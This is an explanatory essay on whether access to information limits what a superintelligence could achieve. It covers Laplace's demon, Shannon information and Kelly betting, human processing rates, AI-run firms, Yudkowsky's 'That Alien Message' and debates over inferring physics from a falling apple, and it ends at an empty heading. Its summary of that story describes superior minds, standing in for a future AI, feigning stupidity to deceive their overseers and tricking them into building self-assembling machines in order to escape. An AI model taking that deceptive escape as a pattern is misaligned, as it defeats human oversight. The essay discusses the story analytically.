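# Information limits on superintelligence: what complete access to information would achieve, and what the limits on it imply

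## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Laplace's intellect, later named Laplace's demon, is a thought experiment about prediction that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814. He imagined a mind that knows, at a single instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe. For such a mind "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as fully as the past.

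Most people who quote the passage quote it for its determinism, the doctrine that the present state of the world fixes every later state. But Laplace also claims that a mind needs two powers in order to predict. In the English translation, *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), his intellect has all the data and is "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis". A being with all the data but no capacity for analysis could not work out tomorrow's weather, while one that could do any amount of mathematics but had no data could not tell you whether it was raining outside. Real minds and machines have some of each power, and the dispute about superintelligence is partly about which of the two is in short supply.

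Laplace's own examples include a prediction that needed more calculation and one that needs more information. The astronomer Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one comet, and announced its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. The old sightings and the law of gravitation were already available, but someone still had to do the arithmetic. Alexis Clairaut worked out how far Jupiter and Saturn had pulled the comet off its course and, "after immense calculations", put its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. It arrived in mid-March, and Laplace still counts the prediction as a success. He compares the comet with a molecule of air, whose path he takes to be just as regular as a planet's. Calculation can't predict the molecule's path, because nobody knows where it is or what is about to hit it.

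Laplace counts knowledge of the forces among the data, but later writers separate the two. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence divides what the demon has into laws, data and computing power. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) defines each part. Dynamical omniscience means having the true equations, observational omniscience means having the true starting state, and computational omniscience is the ability to calculate a system's later state from any starting state, arbitrarily fast. The paper then introduces two apprentices who lack some of these. The Freshman has only computational omniscience. The Senior Apprentice also has the true equations, but her measurements are noisy, so she cannot say exactly what a chaotic system will do, because small errors at the start grow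 quickly in such systems.

The laws are hard to classify in this scheme. They are information like any other if somebody has already found them and a mind can look them up, but they are a product of thinking if the mind infers them from observations. One of the main disagreements is about how many observations that inference takes.

Laplace thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the demon. He introduced the demon to explain why people need probability, which he describes as relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge. Lawrence thinks this was the real point of the passage. He also wonders whether a proof that the laws, the data or the computation cannot be reduced to something simpler would show that demon-like intelligences are impossible, and says he doesn't know. Such a proof would be valuable, but it would not by itself rule out superintelligence,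 which need not be demon-like.

### Superintelligence and omniscience

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including creative work in science, wisdom and skill with people. This definition compares a machine with people, whereas omniscience is a far higher, absolute standard that requires knowing every fact, including future ones. A machine could misjudge next year's election, have no idea what is in a sealed envelope, and still be a superintelligence if it did much better than the best people at nearly everything that matters. Since people don't know everything either, a proof that no mind can know everything does not rule out superintelligence.

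In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects organised so that together they far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares the first two at finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one, unless they find a clever way to divide the work.

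The threshold for collective superintelligence has to be high, or many existing groups would already qualify. In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community outright, arguing that they are not intellects and that they do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Each form of superintelligence strengthens different abilities that Laplace gave his demon. Speed adds only computation. A collective can also observe from many places, and so may bring in more data. Quality, if it exists, means getting more out of the same data. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) questioned whether speed belongs on the list. He found it hard to connect speed as such with any advance in a program's intelligence, since enough processors working in parallel can always supply more of it. He suggested that a superintelligence's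 advantage might come from a very large memory with an efficient and reliable way of finding things in it. That advantage would be much closer to the demon's first power, having the data, than to its second, computing with it.

### Four steps of a decision

Laplace's intellect only predicts, whereas a decision-maker has to turn a fact about the world into a result in the world. That takes four steps: observing the fact, transmitting the observation to the decision-maker, processing it into a choice, and acting on that choice.

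A doctor has a patient with a high fever caused by bacteria in the blood. The right antibiotic depends on which bacteria they are. To find out, the laboratory lets the bacteria in a blood sample multiply until there are enough to identify. This commonly takes a day or more, and until then the doctor can only make an educated guess, so the limit is observation. If the laboratory has the answer on Friday evening but the ward does not read it until Monday, the limit is transmission. With another patient, every result is already in the chart, and together they point to a rare disease that the doctor once read about but does not think of, so the limit is processing. Sometimes the diagnosis is right and early, but the bacteria resist every drug the hospital has, and the limit is what the doctor can do.

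Suppose the blood culture takes 24 hours, the message 2 hours, the doctor's thinking 10 minutes, and getting the drug into the patient 1 hour. A doctor who thought a million times faster would save ten minutes out of more than 27 hours, and would experience the wait for the culture as about 2,700 years. But suppose the chart of the patient with the rare disease had been complete for two years while one specialist after another misread it. A better mind would have saved nearly all of that time. Improvements can also change which step is slowest. If the hospital buys a test that identifies bacteria in one hour, the two-hour message becomes the slowest step.

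An information bottleneck is the point at which the flow of information, through observation and transmission, limits how good a decision can be. (Machine-learning researchers also use the phrase for an unrelated method of compressing data.) It is harder to tell whether such a bottleneck holds back civilisation as a whole than whether it holds back one ward. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) pointed to human brain power rather than to observation or transmission, calling it arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of human civilisation.

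The steps also form a loop, because people can act in order to observe. A doctor may give a drug and watch whether the fever falls, and people learned much of what they know about medicine this way.

### How to count information

"Complete access to information" is vague without a way to measure information. The standard unit, the bit, comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon treated a message as a selection from a set of possible messages and set its meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. One bit is the information you gain by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. A switch with two positions stores one bit, and N switches store N bits, because together they have 2 to the power N possible states. A decimal digit holds about 3.3 bits.

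When the possibilities are not equally likely, an outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so that rare outcomes carry more. Shannon puts the frequency of the letter E in English at 12% and that of W at 2%. An E therefore carries about 3.1 bits and a W about 5.6, and it is no accident that telegraphers gave E the shortest signal they had, a single dot. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the outcomes:

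H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

Entropy measures how uncertain you are about an outcome before you learn it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has 0.97 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity tells you, on average, about another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is your uncertainty about X before you learn Y and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For example, if a friend whose tips are right 60% of the time tells you how a fair coin landed, your uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.97 bits, the uncertainty of a 60/40 coin. The tip therefore carries about 0.03 bits. Tips that are right half the time carry no information, while tips that are always wrong carry 1 bit, the same as tips that are always right.

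Learning something true and relevant reduces your uncertainty on average, but it can increase it in a particular case. In one of Laplace's examples, one of three urns is full of black balls and the other two are full of white, but you don't know which is which. You are going to draw a ball from urn C. The chance of black is one third, and your uncertainty about the colour is 0.92 bits. If you learn that urn A holds white balls, the chance of black rises to one half and your uncertainty rises to 1 bit. If you learn instead that urn A holds black balls, you know that C holds white, and no uncertainty remains. Averaged over both cases, looking into urn A leaves 0.67 bits of uncertainty, a reduction of about 0.25 bits.

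Mutual information is the right measure for most of the effects of having more data, because the volume of data is a very poor guide to how much it helps answer a question. A disk full of random noise contains no information about whether a patient has pneumonia. A chest X-ray might fill ten megabytes, or 80 million bits, but it can provide at most one bit of information about the diagnosis, because the answer is either yes or no.

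The 60% tip, which carries 0.03 bits, is worth 20 cents on average on a single one-dollar bet at even odds. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) showed that when a gambler can keep betting at fair odds, the fastest rate at which their money can grow equals the rate at which they receive information. With the 60% tip, the best policy is to stake a fifth of one's money on every toss, which makes the money grow by about 2% a toss.

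| How often the tip is right | Bits per tip | Best long-run growth per toss at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.03 | 2% |
| 75% | 0.19 | 14% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 44% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

*The Kelly Criterion*, an online tutorial, describes a gambler who starts with $100 and typically wins 180 of 300 tosses. If he stakes a flat dollar on each toss, he gains $60 on average. If he instead stakes a fifth of the pot each time, a run with 180 wins would leave him with about $42,000. So a weak signal carrying the same number of bits can be worth a great deal to someone who can use it repeatedly and raise the stakes, but very little to someone who must decide once.

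Two more quantities describe how information travels. Bandwidth is the number of bits a channel can carry per second (Shannon called this capacity). In Shannon's example, a teletype has 32 symbols, each worth 5 bits, so at ten symbols a second it can carry 50 bits per second. That is the maximum, and the actual rate depends on what the source sends. Latency is how long a signal takes to arrive, whatever the bandwidth. A van that takes a day to deliver a thousand ten-terabyte disks has a bandwidth of nearly a trillion bits per second and a latency of a day. A nurse who shouts "stop" across a ward sends only a bit or two, but they arrive almost immediately. For a decision due in the next minute, the shout is the better channel. Engineers can keep raising bandwidth by adding more channels, but the speed of light sets a minimum latency.

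### Three questions and three views

Three questions recur in the dispute over information and superintelligence. Would complete information alone make a decision-maker vastly more capable? Can anyone have such information, given that much of it is scattered, unrecorded or not yet in existence? Do the limits on having it prevent machines from far surpassing people, only slow their progress, or only rule out omniscience?

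One view is that decision-makers mainly lack access to information, and that a mind with complete and immediate information would be vastly more capable than any we know. A second is that a strong enough mind needs little information because it learns so much more from each observation. A third is that new knowledge comes from experiments and experience, which happen at their own pace, so no mind, however strong, can learn much faster than they allow.

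## The case that access to information is what holds decision-makers back

The head of a large organisation bases decisions on a very small sample of what its members know, and other people choose that sample. People who think this is the main problem with human decisions can start with an estimate of how slowly a person takes in information.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second, although their senses gather about a billion bits per second. The two Caltech biologists used existing data rather than new experiments. They searched old studies, popular science articles and Guinness World Records for timed tasks and converted the results into bits, according to Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*.

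To make the conversion, they count the different things a person might do next, including only differences that matter to the task. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key a little harder doesn't. A fast typist copying a manuscript manages 120 words a minute, or about 10 letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit once you have seen the text before it, compared with nearly 5 bits if the letters were chosen at random. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. Typists seem to rely on this predictability, because they slow down sharply when copying random letters.

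In *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, The Transmitter's interview with both researchers, Meister argues that slow fingers don't explain the limit, because people take information in no faster than they type it out. One of the researchers' examples is a sport in which competitors study a scrambled Rubik's Cube, then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2 to the power 65 arrangements, so the solver has to take in about 65 bits. When Tommy Cherry set a world record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, he spent about 5.5 of them looking, so he took in roughly 12 bits per second. If his hands had been the bottleneck, turning the cube should have taken far longer than looking at it, but it took only about 7 seconds.

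| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 bits | 1 second | 10 |
| Following a talk at 160 words a minute | 13 bits | 1 second | 13 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's Cube | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising 1,467 binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 5 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 18 |

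These are rough figures. Zheng and Meister's list also includes reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and recognising objects at 30 to 50, and it leaves out activities such as dancing, where it is hard to define a correct performance. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the range as about 5 to 20. People take in information slowly at any of these rates. At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes in a hundred years.

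The billion bits of sensory input are less certain. Zheng and Meister calculate that each cone, one of the eye's colour-sensing cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye can transmit 1.6 billion. Much less leaves the eye. They estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, and Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, cite an estimate of about 10 million for the human retina, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. So people act on somewhere between a millionth and a hundred-millionth of their sensory input.

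Critics mostly object to what the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, but told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals we use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a body's posture takes about 465 bits per second, tracking 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, ten times a second. Zheng and Meister would not count most of that, since most small changes of posture don't affect the task.

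Unconscious learning is harder to dismiss. Zheng and Meister discuss an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly reorganised to suit. The kittens had seen lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Describing that change takes only about 2 bits, so Zheng and Meister conclude that the kittens acquired 2 bits. But that figure is the length of a summary of what the kittens learned, and it doesn't measure how much their brains had to take in to learn it. Meister told Neith that fast unconscious processing is possible in principle, but that he knows of no demonstrated case.

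The conscious rate is the one that matters for someone deciding on a budget or a merger, and it is low. That doesn't necessarily make the decisions bad. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* that a short sentence can convey a great deal to someone who shares the speaker's background, because the speaker only has to supply what is new. A finance director who tells the board "the bank has pulled out" has sent very few bits, but they may be all the board needs. Ten bits per second might therefore be enough if they were always the bits most relevant to the decision.

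But somebody has to choose which facts reach the decision-maker. In one person, the low rate is a limit on processing, since the eyes deliver far more than the rest of the brain can use. In an organisation, it also limits transmission. What a salesperson learns from a customer has to pass through a manager and then the manager's manager. Each can read and write only so fast, and each drops most of the message without knowing what the person at the top would have wanted to hear.

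### A company run by copies of one mind

In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined a firm without this problem. All the firm's workers and managers are AI systems that can do basically anything a person can. Patel thinks most people underestimate such a firm because they ask how smart each system will be, whereas its main advantages are collective and have "nothing to do with raw IQ". In Bostrom's terms, he is describing a collective superintelligence.

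His example is Google. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gets filtered reports and dashboards, attends the key meetings and reads summaries, but he can't know the full story behind every product launch and technical decision. Suppose each of 200,000 employees writes 1,000 words a day. At 238 words a minute, the reading speed that Xie and Alanwar give for non-fiction, Pichai would need about 14,000 hours to read one day's output, which is more than a year and a half without sleep.

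An AI Pichai could read it all by running on more chips. Patel imagines copies of it replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, reviewing every change to the code and answering every customer's message. Each copy would still have read only its own part, so he adds a central system, "mega-Sundar", that absorbs what the copies have learned, much as Tesla's driving software learns from the records of millions of drivers. The copies might send it written summaries or the numerical representations that neural networks use internally. Engineers might also edit its parameters directly to add a particular insight.

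The essay is most persuasive about tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot readily put into words or data. An experienced engineer can spend years training a successor and still fail to pass on some of what she knows, and no report to head office will contain it. If an AI did the engineer's job, its skills would be stored in its parameters, so copying the parameters would copy the skills even if no one could explain them.

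Merging is a much bigger assumption than copying. Anyone who has a model's files can copy it exactly, but the copies then learn different things, and merging them means combining what a million of them have learned without losing or garbling it. Patel expects future systems to do this almost perfectly, but he doesn't show that they can. If they can't, the copies will have to write one another reports, which would leave the firm with a faster version of its original problem.

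He also argues from history that larger populations have tended to come up with more ideas. He quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who thinks that societies differ in inventiveness largely because information moves more freely through some than through others. On this reasoning, a firm of millions of AIs that share everything should be extraordinarily inventive. But larger populations also try more things, and a wider variety of things because people differ. It isn't clear how much of the historical effect came from sharing, or whether a million copies of one mind would reproduce the part that didn't.

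Mega-Sundar would also plan. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for it. In his example, it considers how the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, would react if Google bought eBay. It simulates three years of the market to predict the likely outcome, then uses its last five minutes of computing time to evaluate 1,000 other strategies. Sharing information among the copies helps less here. They may have seen everything that happens inside Google and still not know how the commission will vote, so most of the gain would have to come from the quality of the simulation.

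Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He also accepts an argument from the essayist Gwern Branwen that planning inside a firm needs a test from outside, which in a market economy is profit and loss. Internal planning can be more efficient in the short run, but a firm that grows too large may drift away from what customers want, and only the slower outside test will correct it. Patel thinks better AI may shift the balance towards larger firms, though he still expects markets to provide the test. This is a large concession, because it means that a firm that knew everything that had ever happened inside it would still have to put a product on sale to find out whether anyone wanted it.

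### Widening the channel into the brain

If machines can share information so freely, people may want a faster connection too. Elon Musk makes this argument for Neuralink, his brain-implant company. In 2018 remarks that Zheng and Meister quote, he said that people have a "bandwidth problem", and that Neuralink's long-term purpose was a connection good enough for us to be "symbiotic with AI". He said of typing, "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow."

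Zheng and Meister think Musk is under an illusion when he assumes that his thoughts are already there and only need a way out. At 10 bits per second, you could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as though you could have them all at once, but they come one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead.

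The estimates behind that prediction all come from people using ordinary bodies and tools. Jiang notes that they don't rule out a faster stream of inner thought, which nobody has measured, but still expects the gains from wider interfaces to diminish. More electrodes pick up more brain activity, including words that a person considered and rejected, but the person still has to decide what to say. Implants can help people a lot without exceeding that limit. Zheng and Meister mention one that decodes the intended speech of people who can't speak, at up to 62 words a minute, about half the speed of the fast typist.

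Musk's remark is about getting information out of the brain. In the second chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom responded to the hope of getting more information in. He pointed out that the eye already transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and that a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. In his view, we are limited by how quickly the brain can extract meaning from data. Faster input would therefore help little unless someone also upgraded the parts of the brain that process it. Those parts make up nearly the whole brain, so upgrading them would amount to building an artificial intelligence, which would not need to be inside a skull.

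Attempts to restore sight fit this account. Researchers have put electrodes into the eyes of blind people and driven them with signals from a video camera, but Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work all the patients remain legally blind. Zheng and Meister favour a device that recognises the objects and people in front of the user and names them aloud. It sends far fewer bits, but a computer has already interpreted the scene. The implants may have failed for other reasons, such as crude electrodes, so their failure is only weak evidence about bandwidth.

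Bostrom's reply depends on the fact that nobody can enlarge a brain. A company whose AI can't keep up with the incoming data can buy more chips, or run more copies and give each a share of the work. Machines already act on information faster than people can. According to Zheng and Meister, programs may play against humans in tournaments of the video game StarCraft only if they are slowed to a human rate of action. So although the brain's limit on processing makes a wider channel nearly useless to Musk, it is no reason to think one would be useless to a machine.

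In the hospital, a faster test made the message to the ward the slowest step. Enlarging a machine's processing could likewise expose a new limit, but that limit could be on what the machine can do rather than on what it can observe. If an AI executive made much better decisions than Pichai, the reason could be that it saw more or that it did more thinking. Giving it only the reports and dashboards that he gets would show which. If it did almost as well with those, access to information was not the main constraint.

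### What has to be true for more information to help

Anyone who expects enormous gains from access to information must assume that the relevant facts exist in recordable form, that they can reach the decision-maker in time, and that having more of them improves the choice.

A supermarket chain has a record of everything it sold yesterday, but probably not of what shoppers looked for and didn't find. Cameras might help with that, but they can't show how shoppers would respond to a product that nobody has made yet. Records can also lack skills. Ege Erdil, one of Patel's collaborators on the essay, told Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away* that many human skills lack good training data. Copies of an AI worker can share a skill perfectly, but one of them has to acquire it first. Better recording could close this gap, or the gap could be permanent, as the economist Friedrich Hayek believed of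 much of the knowledge an economy runs on.

The machine's clearest advantage over a chain of managers is speed, because what one copy learns could reach all the others almost at once. But no copy can get information from outside the firm before that information exists. To learn how many customers will renew a one-year contract, the firm has to wait a year, however many copies it runs.

More information isn't always better, either. In a footnote to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel wonders whether AIs should keep communicating in something like words even if they could share their internal states directly, since having to compress a thought can turn information into insight. The philosopher Frederick Eberhardt told Neith that AI systems process vastly more than 10 bits per second, yet what they produced was "still only a glimmer" of what people seem able to do. AI has improved a great deal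 since then, but processing information at a high rate still doesn't guarantee good thinking.

In 2025, Erdil gave the example of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, playing the video game Pokémon Red. There is a huge amount about the game on the internet, and he thought Claude could probably give fairly decent advice on getting out of Mount Moon, one of the game's caves. But when Claude itself played the game, it was stuck there for 48 hours.

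## The case that a strong enough mind needs little information

Claude was stuck in Mount Moon even though it had probably read plenty about how to get out. People who hold the second view think much of human ignorance is like this, in that we already have the evidence but fail to see what follows from it. They think a much better mind would need far less evidence to reach the same conclusions. The best-known argument for this view is a short story.

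### A message from the stars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher best known for his warnings about AI, set his story *That Alien Message* (2008) in a world much like ours, except that the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. In the story, the stars begin to change in brightness. Once a second, a single star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, with the changes timed so that they look regular only from Earth. If brighter stands for one and dimmer for zero, the sky is transmitting one bit per second.

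Within hours, people notice that the message comes in groups of 32 bits, and that each group resembles both its neighbour and the group 512 places away. The message must therefore be a grid 512 cells wide, something like a picture. It stops after a month and a half, when 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits, have arrived. Physicists and cryptographers work on it for years, and two theories survive. One is that the grid is a flat image of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it shows a cellular automaton, a pattern that develops as each cell follows a simple rule. Anyone can invent a theory to fit data they have already seen, so occasionally someone shows brilliant students only the first 32 rows and checks whether their theories predict the other 224.

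Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits show that the objects have moved slightly, as the five-dimensional theory allows, and that the automaton theory is wrong. The third grid, after another ten years, shows how the motion is changing, and the physicists have to revise their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. By then they have worked out much of another universe's physics, mostly from three grids that together contain fewer bits than two frames from a webcam.

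The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and our universe is a simulation on one of their computers. The humans pretend to be stupid, talk their way onto the aliens' internet, and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the aliens. Readers are meant to see themselves in the aliens and a future AI in the humans.

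The humans' main advantage is that they have an enormous amount of time to think about each bit they receive. They also need more than the grids to escape. They first read the aliens' physics papers, which report experiments the humans could not have done, and then get the aliens' laboratories to make things for them. So even in the story, a few million bits are enough to work out some laws of physics but not to act on them.

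### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky then turns to our own universe and claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time. A Bayesian mind gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Relativity would be "under direct consideration", though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He adds that the machine might guess the theory from the first frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass.

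The third frame matters because one frame shows where the apple is, two show how fast it is moving, and three show that it is speeding up. One bit of information can eliminate, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility in about a million, and n bits can separate at most 2ⁿ. The laws of physics are short. If a law takes 1,000 bits to write down, 1,000 perfectly informative bits would be enough to pick it out from every other law of that length. People receive far more than that and, by Zheng and Meister's estimate, act on very little of it. There seems to be plenty of room to use information better, although much of what the brain discards is repetitive.

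Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction as the theoretical limit. This idealised method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting probability. The method then discards every program that fails to reproduce the data. It would take infinite computing power, so nobody can run it. Yudkowsky argues that human science comes nowhere near this limit. He would bet that even a superintelligence won't come close to it, though not at very extreme odds.

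The claim about the apple can be tested with arithmetic. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits before compression, so three frames contain about 22 million. One reader who defended Yudkowsky online guessed that general relativity would fit in less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. The frames contain over 2,500 times that many, so the number of bits is not the obstacle.

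But as with the chest X-ray, nearly all of these bits are irrelevant to the question. They describe the apple's skin, the lighting and the noise in the camera. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and each frame shows an area one metre high. An apple dropped at the first frame has fallen 2.2 centimetres by the third, which is about ten pixels. At the Earth's surface, the predictions of relativity and Newton differ by roughly one part in a billion. That difference would change the apple's position by less than the width of an atom, or about a hundred-millionth of a pixel. Averaging over the thousand or so pixels the apple covers might make the measurement thirty times more precise, but it would still be millions of times too crude.

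In Bayesian terms, the odds of relativity against Newton change like this:

odds after the frames = odds before × P(frames | relativity) / P(frames | Newton)

The two theories predict the same pixels, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. A mind that prefers simple laws would set the odds before the first frame by the length of each theory. If relativity takes 10 more bits to state than Newton's theory, its odds are about 1 to 1,000, and it might well be under consideration. If it takes 100 more bits, its odds are about 1 to 10³⁰, and it would be strange to describe it as under "direct consideration".

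It is unsettled whether Newton's theory of gravity is simpler than Einstein's. Defenders of the claim that a strong enough mind needs little information say Newton's theory seems simpler to us because we learn it first. A mind that found curved geometry as natural as flat geometry might need no more symbols for Einstein's equations than for Newton's. That could be right, but then the mind would be getting relativity from the mathematics it finds natural, and it would have considered the theory just as seriously without ever seeing an apple fall.

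### What the camera leaves out

In a 2023 post on whether a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from a falling apple, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal makes the most thorough attack on the claim. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would assign a high probability to Newton's theory of gravity after three frames, and a fairly high probability to Einstein's after a single frame and a blade of grass. Yudkowsky hedged his claim about Einstein's theory, so it is weaker than titotal's reading of it. But most of titotal's objections start with Newton's theory and apply to both versions of the claim.

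The frames show an apple accelerating downwards, which has simpler explanations than masses attracting each other. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's theory, the machine would have to suppose that something about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple lies out of view. If the frames showed two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the apples would attract each other with less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze would push on them billions of times harder. They would appear to fall side by side without moving towards each other, which would look like evidence that masses don't attract.

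A blade of grass is no more informative, because its shape depends on its weight, density and internal structure, and a camera records none of these separately. In titotal's view, this is why physicists needed experiments that isolate one quantity at a time. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in the eighteenth century by hanging a rod from a fine wire beside heavy lead balls and shielding the apparatus from draughts. The early evidence for relativity came from a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit and from starlight that bent by about a two-thousandth of a degree as it passed the sun during an eclipse, neither of which would show up in a video of an apple.

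titotal also thinks the first few frames give a misleading impression of how fast learning can go. The step from no pictures of the world to one rules out an enormous number of possible worlds, and three frames introduce motion and acceleration. Once the machine knows that the apple falls at a constant acceleration, though, the two-thousandth frame is almost the same as the one before. Better equipment doesn't necessarily help. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records very little.

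The defenders can fairly reply that supposing an unseen planet isn't so odd, since any sensible mind will expect the world to continue beyond the edge of the picture. The spaceship explanation also supports Yudkowsky's argument more than titotal allows, because Einstein's path to general relativity began when he realised that someone inside a closed box could not tell gravity from steady acceleration. A machine that listed both explanations and noticed that no frame could distinguish them would have had the same idea.

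Some defenders go further and argue that apples, grass and cameras can exist only in universes with suitable chemistry, so their existence is strong evidence about physics. titotal anticipated this argument. The post invites readers to work out relativity from a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then reveals at the end that both are computer graphics made without Newton's or Einstein's gravity. A defender can answer that somebody must have made the pictures, and that the machine could reason about what kind of universe contains such people. It could, but it would then be reasoning about far more than a falling apple, and it would need to know a great deal about how universes produce people.

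I would not want the whole view to depend on this example, and it doesn't have to.

 titotal agrees that an AI with the information physicists had could have found the same laws "way, way faster" than they did. That is a large concession to the second view, because it means that the evidence was sitting there for years before anyone understood it.

### Inference takes work

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, raises a different objection. The post quotes Yudkowsky's claim without its hedge and agrees with titotal that the claim is false. But it argues that even if three frames did contain enough information to discover gravity, no superintelligence could make the discovery.

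Some conclusions don't follow from the data. If a man says he has three siblings, the first male and the second female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third. Other conclusions do follow, but take too much work to reach. A map contains everything you need to find the shortest route through 200 cities, yet trying every route would take longer than the universe has existed.

The route example is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. Their methods rule out most routes without trying them, as Yudkowsky would expect a clever mind to do. Codes are a better example. A long encrypted message usually contains enough information to determine its key, but if the code is good, nobody knows a practical way to find the key.

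The post also argues that a mind is good at drawing conclusions because of what it has already learned. A child learns to multiply before learning about powers, and a mind that knew nothing would have to build up every such idea in order. The author therefore thinks that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is mathematically impossible, but strongly believes that superintelligence itself is possible. The post doesn't prove the impossibility, and the author admits in a footnote that the number of steps needed to discover gravity might be manageable.

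If the argument is right, it still matters whether "little information" means little in total or little that is new. The humans in Yudkowsky's story needed little new information because they already had a whole civilisation's mathematics and physics before the first star flickered. A machine that has read most of what people have written would be in a similar position, and this version of the second view is much easier to believe than the one about a newborn mind and a webcam.

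Even knowledgeable people can find it hard to infer a short rule from plenty of data. In 2022, someone posted a file of numbers online and asked readers to work out the short program that had produced it, which they did in two days. *Challenge*, a follow-up, presented the output of a program of about the same length that used only basic arithmetic, logic and lists. Its designer expected nobody to solve it, partly because the first puzzle had been unusually easy: each number depended in a simple way on two earlier ones. A superintelligence would presumably do better at such puzzles, but they show that a short rule can still be hard to find.

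### How much data people and machines need

A learner's sample efficiency is how little data it needs to reach a given level of skill. Language models do badly by this measure. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* describes their training text as terabytes in size. A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day will have met about 146 million words by the age of 20. That is less than a gigabyte of text, so even one terabyte is over a thousand times as much.

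The comparison is rough because it leaves out everything the person saw and touched, and because the model learns about far more subjects than any one person does. People also start with what evolution has given them. But a reader of the post pointed out that human DNA takes up less than a gigabyte, so evolution can't have supplied terabytes of knowledge that way. The author replied that turning DNA into a person also uses information in the mother's body and in the cell's machinery. Another reader added nine times the DNA's information to account for that, and the total was still less than 10 gigabytes.

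People are therefore good evidence that a mind can learn from much less data than language models use, but not that it could learn from much less than people do, which is what the second view requires. A third reader offered AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example. It started with only the rules of chess or Go and taught itself to play better than anyone ever had. But it did so by playing an enormous number of games against itself, which it could do because it had the rules, whereas in physics people are still trying to discover them.

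### A discovery in old data

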